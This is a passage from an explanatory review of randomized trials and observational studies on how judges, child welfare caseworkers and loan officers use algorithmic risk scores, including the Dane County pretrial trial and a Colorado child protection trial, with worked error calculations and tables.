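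College admissions also have no later outcome, comparable to a missed court date, that shows whether a decision was right, so the experiment could not measure whether officers used the score well.

### What each change improved

Compared with showing people the plain score, the four procedures in the 2019 experiment had these effects.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Relying on the right scores | Equal treatment by race |
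|---|---|---|---|
| Predict first | Slightly better | No better | Gap smaller, not clearly gone |
| Pre-filled answer | No clear change | No better | Gap remained |
| Explanation | No clear change | Better for loans only | Gap remained |
| Outcome feedback | Worse | No better | Gap wider |

The court's warnings did not improve accuracy, and none of the experiments described here tested yellow flags on risk scores. Advice that appeared only when a person needed it did improve decisions.

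Having reviewers make their own prediction before they see the score is the best supported of these changes, and a court could adopt it quickly and easily. But it is a poor safeguard against a wrong score. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, many people who had judged a case correctly on their own changed their answer after seeing a wrong rating.

The middle column of the table also measures error detection only indirectly, because Green and Chen did not plant any errors. To test whether a procedure helps reviewers catch errors, researchers would need to give them a score based on a false entry and a record that contradicts that entry, then vary what else they see. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally created nearly these conditions, but every screener there used the same procedure.

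## Trials and natural comparisons with working judges

The 2020 sentencing experiment involved 340 real judges but a hypothetical defendant. To learn how a risk score affects a working court, researchers have to follow actual defendants. One team has done this with a randomized trial. Others have used court records from places where chance or a change in the law created conditions close to an experiment.

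### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. The trial tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit to be released. A fixed formula combined the PSA's three scores with other information, such as the type of charge, and recommended one or the other.

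Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they came in, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into one group.

In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record. The trial therefore compares the judge's decisions with and without the algorithm, when the judge has the kind of private information that laboratory participants lacked.

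The published results cover only the first year of cases, with 12 months of follow-up, and include only each person's first case. There are 1,891 such cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without it. The trial's reports sometimes refer to "judges", but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), which reuses the trial's data, states that only one judge took part.

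In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations. Without the printout, the judge's decisions still matched the recommendation in just under 70% of cases, so agreement is a poor measure of influence. Seeing the printout raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

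### Counting errors when some outcomes are missing

In this trial, a false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Nobody can count the false positives because of selective labels, meaning that the data don't show whether people given cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues still found a way to measure how much the printout changed the number of false positives.

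Let B be the share of defendants who get cash bail, and let q be the share who would be rearrested if the judge gave everyone a signature bond. The people who get cash bail are either false positives (FP) or true positives (TP), who would have been rearrested. The people who would be rearrested are either true positives or false negatives (FN). So

B = FP + TP

q = FN + TP

Subtracting the second line from the first removes TP and leaves

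FP = B + FN − q

The court knows B and FN but not q. However, the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with the defendant, so q should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. When researchers subtract one group's false positives from the other's, q cancels:

change in FP = change in B + change in FN

Suppose a court sets cash bail for 30% of defendants without the score and 33% with it, and the share of defendants who are released and rearrested falls from 20% to 19%. False positives then rise by 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points, whatever the value of q.

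| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 30% | 33% | +3 |
| False negatives | 20% | 19% | −1 |
| False positives, if q is 30% | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| False positives, if q is 40% | 10% | 12% | +2 |

Total errors rise by 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the score has made this court's decisions slightly worse if the two kinds of error are equally bad. It has improved them if a needless cash bail is less than half as bad as a release followed by a new arrest.

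The method needs no assumption about why the judge sets bail in a particular case, which is its main advantage over studies that have to guess what detained people would have done. But it assumes that the printout affects new arrests only through the choice between bond and bail. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the judge also used the scores to decide who should have drug tests or monitoring, conditions the analysis ignores.

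### Little change with the score

The 2020 report includes the counts needed to do the calculation for new arrests. The intervals below come from simple differences between the groups.

| | Without PSA | With PSA | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to +4.3) |
| False negatives | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 (−4.8 to +2.7) |
| False positives | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 (−5.2 to +3.8) |
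| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |

Every interval includes zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total. They found no significant change for men, women, white or non-white defendants either.

The printout affected individual decisions but hardly changed the cash bail rate. The judge became less likely to release people for whom the PSA recommended bail and less likely to set bail for people it recommended releasing, and these shifts largely offset each other.

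Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and conclude from it that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. That conclusion is fair, but the trial is much weaker evidence on whether the printout made decisions better or worse. If the printout only ever moved the judge toward its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if every change corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only about 5.6 percentage points, and the interval above can't exclude a fall of that size.

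More data will make the estimates only somewhat more precise. The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those the trial enrolled, so the full set should have roughly 4,700. That would narrow the interval for all errors from about 7 points on either side to between 4 and 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings.

In the first analysis, Imai and colleagues also thought the printout might make the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. In their counts, the cash bail rate for women was 21% without the printout and 16% with it, while for men it was 26% and 28%. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so chance could easily produce a gap like this.

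### Why the tool alone gives only a range

No court in the trial let the PSA decide by itself. But staff had calculated its recommendation in every case, so researchers could ask how well the county would have done by always following it. Cancelling q is not enough to answer this, because some of the outcomes needed for the comparison are missing.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the judge and the tool disagree about 30. In 20 of these, the tool recommends bail but the judge releases the person. Five of the 20 are later rearrested, so the tool was right about five people and wrong about 15. In the other ten, the tool recommends release but the judge sets bail, so nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond.

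| | If none of the ten would be rearrested | If all ten would be |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's extra false positives | +5 | +15 |
| Tool's extra false negatives | −5 | +5 |
| Tool's extra errors in total | 0 | +20 |

The tool therefore makes between 0 and 20 more errors than the judge. More cases would not close the gap between these limits, called bounds, because it comes from missing outcomes. The bounds narrow when the judge releases more of the people whom the tool would release. In Dane County the judge did so more often with the printout, so those cases help narrow the bounds even when comparing the tool with the judge alone.

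The example resembles the real result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the PSA would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the printout. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

The study's conclusion that the PSA alone is less accurate depends partly on how bad each error is considered to be. For new arrests, the judge alone was clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. If the two errors count equally, the data don't show which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting the study tested, from 0.01 to 100.

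A longer preprint of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), also covers missed hearings and new violent arrests. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better once needless bail was weighted at least 1.63 times as heavily as the other error. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35, so the judge was also better with equal weights. But only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so almost any cash bail counts as a mistake by this measure, and whoever sets bail less often will look more accurate.

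The team also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, listed 12 facts about each defendant that the PSA uses, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. Its decisions would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's, in the whole sample and in every subgroup, with no clear difference in false negatives. According to the preprint, they would also have produced more errors overall. The team tested only one model with one prompt, which left out the police officer's account of the arrest. The result can't be extended to the far more capable models of 2026, which nobody has tested on these cases.

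### A strict tool can lose to a random judge

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the group without the printout, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases and the judge set it in 25.2%. This difference could make the PSA look less accurate even if it were better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

The earlier invented court, where 30 of 100 defendants would miss a hearing, shows how. Its score makes 42 errors when it flags 60 people. Suppose a judge ignores the score and detains 20 people at random. On average, six of them would have missed court and 14 would have appeared, while 24 of the people released go on to miss court. The judge makes 38 errors, four fewer than the score, without using any information about the defendants. If the court set the threshold so that the score also flagged 20 people, the score would make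 26 errors.

Most defendants have less than a 50% chance of rearrest, so when both kinds of error are weighted equally, a system usually reduces its errors by releasing more people. The Dane County comparison shows that the judge did better than the PSA combined with the county's formula, but not that the judge was better at predicting who would be rearrested. With the same scores, a formula that recommended cash bail less often might have done better.

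The judge also had information that the PSA did not include, and may have used it well. The trial can't separate the two explanations. The PSA did look useful for one group, people with fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests who also had the violence flag. Showing the judge the PSA only in those cases would have cut the error rate by an estimated one percentage point.

Cash bail also did not always lead to jail. Some people paid and went home, while some people with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority, such as immigration, asked for them to be held. In the group without the printout, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail were still arrested for a new crime. A false positive in this study is therefore an unnecessary cash bail requirement, which may or may not have kept the person in jail.

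### Judges compared at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to remove the difference in strictness between them. The study was not randomized and used court records from a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention, and the judge decides.

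The records run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. Judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Judges detain some defendants whom the algorithm would release, so the comparison requires an estimate of what would have happened if those defendants had been released. Angelova and colleagues based this estimate on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

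In an invented example, three-quarters of defendants score below a cutoff. One judge releases 80% of this group, and 14% of those she releases miss court or are rearrested. Another releases 90%, with a rate of 15%. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would have a rate of 16%, which is the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone below the cutoff. A third judge also releases three-quarters of all her defendants but chooses different people, and 18% of them miss court or are rearrested. Her rate is 2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's estimated rate, although both release the same share of defendants.

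Misconduct rates under the real judges' decisions averaged 2.4 points higher than under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have had lower misconduct rates if they had overridden the algorithm at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were both more accurate and fairer.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so the successful tenth is about six people. Angelova and colleagues allowed for chance when they calculated these shares, which makes the judges' success more believable than that of the 72 participants in the 2018 laboratory study who beat the score over 25 cases each. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated the trend differently, or counted only missed hearings or only new arrests.

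### What the better judges knew

The better judges were similar to the others in age, sex, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who seemed similar. They seem to have differed from the other judges in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have.

To check this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each set of judges to predict their release decisions from the recorded facts alone, as earlier bail research had done. The better judges outperformed their model, so their private information was helping, while the other judges did worse than theirs, so their private information was mostly adding noise.

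The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little about risk, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they released fewer of their other defendants. NBER's chart shows a drop of about 12 percentage points two working periods later. The better judges showed no such lasting drop.

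In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic facts such as race, while the better ones said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. Private facts like these could make an override useful.

The better judges' success may also be due to the release conditions they set. They were more likely to order treatment or counselling, while the weaker judges were more likely to set money bail. If treatment makes people less likely to miss court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she predicts no better than her colleagues. The reason for the lower rate hardly matters to defendants, but it does matter to a court that wants to train judges to predict better.

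The study seems to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the tool. The difference in strictness could explain much of the discrepancy. The tools and courts were also different, and the one judge in Wisconsin could have been as good as the best six judges in the other city.

The two studies also answer somewhat different questions. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the score, so that study shows how they compared with the algorithm. Only the trial tests whether judges do worse without the score.

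### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia is not randomized either. The state introduced a risk tool in 2003 to recommend which offenders could safely avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures toward more lenient sentences, while race predicted longer sentences for Black offenders.

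Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. This was roughly what the legislature wanted, so the judges' discretion seems to have weakened the policy. But they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning those people, the true rise in reoffending would be larger.

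Other comparisons without random assignment are often weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues that covered 22 observational studies of risk tools. On average, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, and reoffending also fell a little. Viljoen and colleagues put little trust in the average because they rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias.

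### Judges who change as they see more scores

The Virginia judges paid less attention to the tool over the years. Changes like this are a problem for the Dane County trial, because its analysis assumes that a judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether the judge saw a score in earlier cases.

Raji and Liu doubt that assumption. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a printout in only half of her cases may decide to ignore it in all of them. She may also learn from the printouts what the tool tends to recommend and apply that to cases without one. Either way, her decisions with and without printouts would differ less than the decisions of a court that always used the tool and a court that never did.

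They model the first possibility with a judge who follows the tool more readily the more often she has seen it. When the tool disagrees with her, her chance of following it is

J = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and the tool disagrees with the judge's own view in 30% of cases. In a trial that shows the score in half of all cases, J settles at 0.4, so the score changes 0.4 × 30% = 12% of the decisions in which it appears. If the court then showed the score in every case, J would rise to 0.6 and the score would change 18% of decisions, so the trial would have underestimated the effect by a third.

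A trial that shows a judge only half the high-risk warnings could instead exaggerate the effect of full use, because she may be able to act on only so many warnings and pay less attention to each as they become more common. In a third scenario, the judge loses trust in the tool as she sees it make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues had tested for such effects by reordering the cases, and found none. Raji and Liu point out that this test would miss the changes they have in mind. Because about half of the cases have printouts throughout the trial, the judge's willingness to follow the tool soon settles at a steady level, which reordering the cases would not reveal.

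Raji and Liu have no evidence that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways. They ran simulations with invented judges on the trial's data and found that how scores were distributed among judges could change the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The trial included only 154 non-white women, so estimates for them were already unstable. The simulations show how large the problem might be if judges behave as modelled.

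Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four separate effects. As an invented example, suppose these are judges' error rates after a year.

| Judge's experience with the score | Error rate today |
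|---|---|
| Has never had it | 30% |
| Sees it today for the first time | 27% |
| Has had it in every case | 29% |
| Had it in every case until today, when it was taken away | 33% |

The immediate effect of the score is a fall of 3 points, from 30% to 27%. The habituation effect, which comes from judges getting used to the score, is a rise of 2 points, from 27% to 29%. Together these make up the global effect of adopting the tool, a fall of 1 point. The skilling effect, found by comparing the last row with the first, is a rise of 3 points, which would mean that judges had become worse at working alone.

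A trial like Dane County's, which shows the same judge the score in some cases but not others, mixes these effects together. If the two groups of cases differ only slightly, the tool may never have helped, or it may have helped at first before the judge stopped paying attention. The judge may also have learned from the scores and begun to make better decisions even in cases without them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing the decision-makers instead of the cases. Some always see the score, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at different times. This separates the four effects, but the estimates are less precise for a given amount of data, and the design needs many judges, so a county with one judge could not use it. The Dane County team still has about 18 months of cases to publish. Those cases could show whether the judge began to agree with the PSA more or less often over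 time, but there is no judge who never saw a score to compare with.

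## Trials and records from child welfare and lending

A caseworker who decides whether to investigate a family has information that laboratory participants lacked. She knows what the caller said about the child, can read years of case notes, and may know the neighbourhood or the family. A loan officer can ask an applicant why his income fell. Both make these decisions every working day and may have to answer for the results. The table compares the 2018 pretrial study with a child protection trial in Colorado.

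| | 2018 laboratory study | Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One online worker | A team, usually of four to six, that must agree |
| Information besides the score | A short profile | The caller's account and the family's records |
| What the score leaves out | Race and gender | The current report, race, ethnicity and disability |
| Time per case | Under 30 seconds for half the participants | 15 minutes or more in about a quarter of cases |
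| At stake for the reviewer | Up to 8 cents | Responsibility for a child's safety |

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect there, a team of workers hears the caller's account read aloud and discusses whether to investigate. The county opens an investigation for about 30% of the children reported.

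The tool works much like Allegheny County's, with scores from 1 to 20 based on the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. A score of 15 means a 14% chance, and a score of 20 means 48%. The model had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and used no information about the current report. Workers could have looked up nearly everything it used, so the score mainly saved them from piecing the history together themselves.

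The first time a household came up, the software randomly assigned it either to a group whose scores the teams could see or to a control group whose scores were hidden. The household stayed in that group if someone reported the family again. An earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues had randomized by day and team, so a family could switch groups between reports. In Colorado, workers looked up every family in the tool, but it displayed no score for the control group. The investigators who later visited homes normally did not know the score either.

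Managers encouraged workers to use the tool but did not require them to. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment, including visits for injuries, emergencies that better care might have prevented, and exposure to drugs. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". They started counting 30 days after the team's decision because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The sample included 4,681 children.

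| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The score probably reduced harm, but the evidence is not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the index runs from about −0.10 to almost zero. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. When they instead counted distinct hospital visits of these kinds, the number fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

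Because the tool was temporarily unavailable, the teams did not see scores for 11% of the children whose scores they were meant to see. Those children did about as well as the control group, which supports the conclusion that the score made the difference.

The February 2026 version is more cautious than earlier ones. It estimates that injury admissions fell by 21%, compared with 29% in an earlier version. Grimon and Mills dropped 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings that did not use the tool. They also found that a software error had made their results on gaps between groups look highly significant when they were not.

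The trial found no significant change in removals from home or in repeat reports. It was too small to settle whether removals changed, since it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change.

### How a score can help people who don't follow it

The teams investigated about the same share of children at each score whether or not they could see it. Seeing the score did not lead them to investigate more children overall or to focus more on those with high scores. A researcher who measured only agreement with the score would have concluded that it had no influence.

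The teams chose different children to investigate when the score was available. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score than without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Nobody had intervened in these cases, so the most likely reason is that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe. Among the children they did investigate, they found injuries in about 11% of cases with the score, compared with 6% without it.

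An invented example shows how this is possible. Ten families all have a score of 18, and the team will investigate three of them whether or not it sees the score. In three of the families, a violent partner has just moved in. Without the score, the team spends most of its meeting reconstructing old reports and picks almost at random, so it finds about one of the families in danger. With the score, the team knows immediately that all ten have long histories, asks what has changed, and finds two.

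The teams' notes fit this account. When workers could see the score, they were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). These changes are small, and the notes are uneven in quality. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. The score reduced the harm index by about 0.3 standard deviations for children with a recent worrying hospital visit and made no difference for the rest.

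Workers also had good reasons not to follow the score. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as clear allegations of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. It also forbids investigating an allegation that would not count as abuse or neglect, however long the family's history. Officials had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. A team that wants to prevent harm should look for the children a visit would help, who aren't always those at highest risk.

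The explanation requires investigations to be very effective. Teams left about 70% of children uninvestigated. If those children were 0.06 standard deviations safer than their counterparts in the control group, the 30% whom the teams investigated must have started out in more danger, by 0.14 standard deviations (0.06 × 70 / 30). Average harm fell by 0.05 across all the children, so the investigated ones ended up slightly better off than their counterparts. Better choices about whom to investigate would not have reduced harm on their own, so the visits and services that followed must have removed all of the extra danger. That is possible, and the estimates are imprecise enough to allow for a smaller effect.

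### Groups, and the tool on its own

Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about equal. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 points with the tool, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

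Harm fell more for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for others. The estimated gaps between groups shrank by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

No team in the trial let the tool decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that it would have done no harm to leave alone the children whom only the teams would have investigated, which favours the tool. They tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have benefited the children whom only the tool would have picked. Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

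Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The evidence that they reduced harm more than the algorithm alone would have is suggestive at best. The designers had also deliberately left the current report out of the model so that workers would have something to add. A tool that used the report might have been harder to outperform. The evidence on equal treatment is stronger. Relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

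In a newer trial, decisions did follow the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Giving supervisors the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

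Fewer reports are less direct evidence of child safety than fewer hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting, so some of the drop in reports may not reflect better treatment at home. Still, two randomized trials now suggest that caseworkers do better with a risk score than without one.

### Allegheny's call screeners

The most-cited evidence from Allegheny County concerns race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared call screeners' decisions with those the tool would have produced by itself. The comparison assumed that relying on the tool alone would mean investigating every child it rated as high-risk.

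In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data had problems, such as errors in children's ID numbers, and sent them a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran every analysis and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases led, or would have led, to an investigation.

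| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The original gaps were 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for the screeners using it, so the main finding still holds, but the comparison of accuracy changed. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. The researchers now say they can't tell which is more accurate.

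The last row of the table shows that screeners' decisions were hardly more equal with the tool than before it. They "reduced" the tool's disparity in the sense that they never adopted that disparity. This is useful to a county considering letting the tool decide alone, but it doesn't show that screeners treat families more equally with the tool than without it. But Rittenhouse and her colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, accounted for other changes over time and concluded that it did narrow racial gaps.

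The hypothetical tool was also stricter than the screeners. Following it would have meant investigating about 59% of the Black and white children in the data, while the screeners investigated about 47%. If the county had used the tool but still investigated only 47%, by taking every child with the "mandatory" label and a random selection of the other high-risk children, the published counts imply that the gap would have been about 15 points. The tool's strictness therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference.

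A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because these figures compare all Black children with all white children without adjusting for any real differences in how much danger they were in. The researchers cannot easily measure that danger, because they judged accuracy by whether a child later went into foster care, and an investigation makes foster care more likely. The cases also were not randomized, so screeners' choices may have depended on facts from the call that are missing from the data.

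Interviews suggest how the screeners reached different decisions. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." If Black parents are more likely to have old records, ignoring those records narrows the racial gap even if the worker isn't thinking about race.

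Workers also disagreed with the tool's prediction target. The tool predicts the chance of removal within two years, but a screener may care more about whether a child is safe tonight. Stapleton and colleagues object that judging screeners by the tool's target scores them on a task they aren't doing. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the screeners' performance difficult to check by any standard.

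This independence may depend on experience. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied the Allegheny software fault, had wondered about this possibility. The senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation in comparable cases, and closer agreement with a score may be better or worse, so the finding doesn't establish which group decided better.

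### Loan officers

In lending, reviewers often have a formal right to depart from the score. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, ten of them at lenders, about German consumer loans of up to roughly one million euros. A bank's software combines the bank's data on an applicant with an outside credit score and displays a traffic light. Green means the loan officer should generally approve the loan, red means she should refuse it, and yellow means the software has no clear answer. In yellow cases, the officer passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers further information and can decide largely independently. This is close to what Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention.

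The software follows rules set by the bank's managers and does not use machine learning, although staff who work with it often call it AI. It has trouble with cases that don't fit its forms. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the software recorded him as having no income. Officers can process such an applicant by hand.

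The same adviser complained that colleagues sometimes refuse to lend to a sound business because another firm in its sector once defaulted. The severance payment is private information that improves the prediction, but the memory of one default is probably noise. Züger and her colleagues did not compare officers' decisions with repayments, so they can't tell from the interviews which kind of override is more common.

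In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the records of a company that lends to small businesses to measure how much loan officers added to loan profits beyond an AI model's recommendations. The officers saw each recommendation before making the final decision. They added more when they collected and used more "soft" information, which comes from conversations and visits and is hard to put into a database. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms, and when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

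The model already used 20,000 variables, according to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), which might leave an officer with little to add. The slides list personal connections and pressure to meet targets as examples of conflicting interests. The company partly controls such pressure, and Chen and colleagues found that soft information was worth more when the company judged officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved.

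These records don't come from an experiment, so officers who collect more soft information may also be better in other ways. Comparing lenders has the same weakness. Costello, Down and Mehta note in *Machine + Man* (2020) that lenders that allow discretion also tend to have different pay schemes and norms, which could affect loan performance directly. To isolate the effect of discretion, they ran a randomized field experiment with 428 lenders that relied heavily on a machine-generated credit model.

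*The Power of Disagreement*, the field experiment in which evaluators corrected a few of an accurate algorithm's mistakes, also tested the effect of encouraging loan officers to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Arizona State University reports that their decisions were more accurate and fairer when they received this encouragement. These evaluators were judging real loan applications, unlike the bankers in the trust-game study.

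### Why the results look better than the laboratory's

Part of the contrast between the child welfare trials and the laboratory studies disappears when they are compared on the same question. The Colorado and Northampton trials compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, and participants in the 2018 laboratory study also did better with the score than without it. The discouraging laboratory result was that people with the score did worse than the score alone. The child welfare trials did not test this directly, and Grimon and Mills's simulation does not settle it. Among the studies in this section, only *The Power of Disagreement* reports that reviewers and an algorithm together beat the algorithm alone in real work.

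Private information is the best-supported explanation for the rest. In Colorado, the tool used information about the family's past, while the workers knew about its present situation. Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed more when they had gathered more information themselves. The blending calculation for the 2018 study predicts this, because people who have different information from the model will make different mistakes. But no trial has given some reviewers the full case and others only the facts the model uses, which would be the cleanest test.

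Teamwork may also have helped in Colorado. Members can correct one another, and anyone with an odd reason for an override has to convince the others. Grimon and Mills compared meetings of different sizes and found no clear difference in how much the score reduced harm, although larger teams showed greater gains in equal treatment on some measures. The county did not assign team sizes at random, and every case went to a team, so the trial can't show how a single caseworker would have done.

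Professional experience alone is not enough. The admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues were experienced, had full files and made real decisions, yet the score they saw hardly affected whom they admitted. The Colorado county had shown its workers examples of when the score would mislead them and told them what the model did and didn't include. Laboratory participants usually got a short tutorial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people do well with an algorithm when they know where they outperform it. The Colorado result fits that suggestion, but the county trained everyone, so the effect of the training is unknown.

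Responsibility for the outcome is the least tested explanation, since none of these studies varied how much workers had to answer for their decisions. Being held responsible could make a caseworker think harder, or make her investigate a family to protect herself.

Wang and Baiocchi's objection to trials that randomize cases applies here, because the same Colorado workers handled cases with and without the score. If workers learned from the scores and applied what they learned to every family, the trial would understate the benefit. The benefit may also have changed over time. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm across the first three quarters of the sample and none in the last. They think this is because there was little time left to observe hospital visits for the last group, but workers losing interest in the score would produce the same pattern.

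## What the results mean for laws that require a human reviewer

Laws on human review differ in how much they expect of the reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

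### What the rules require

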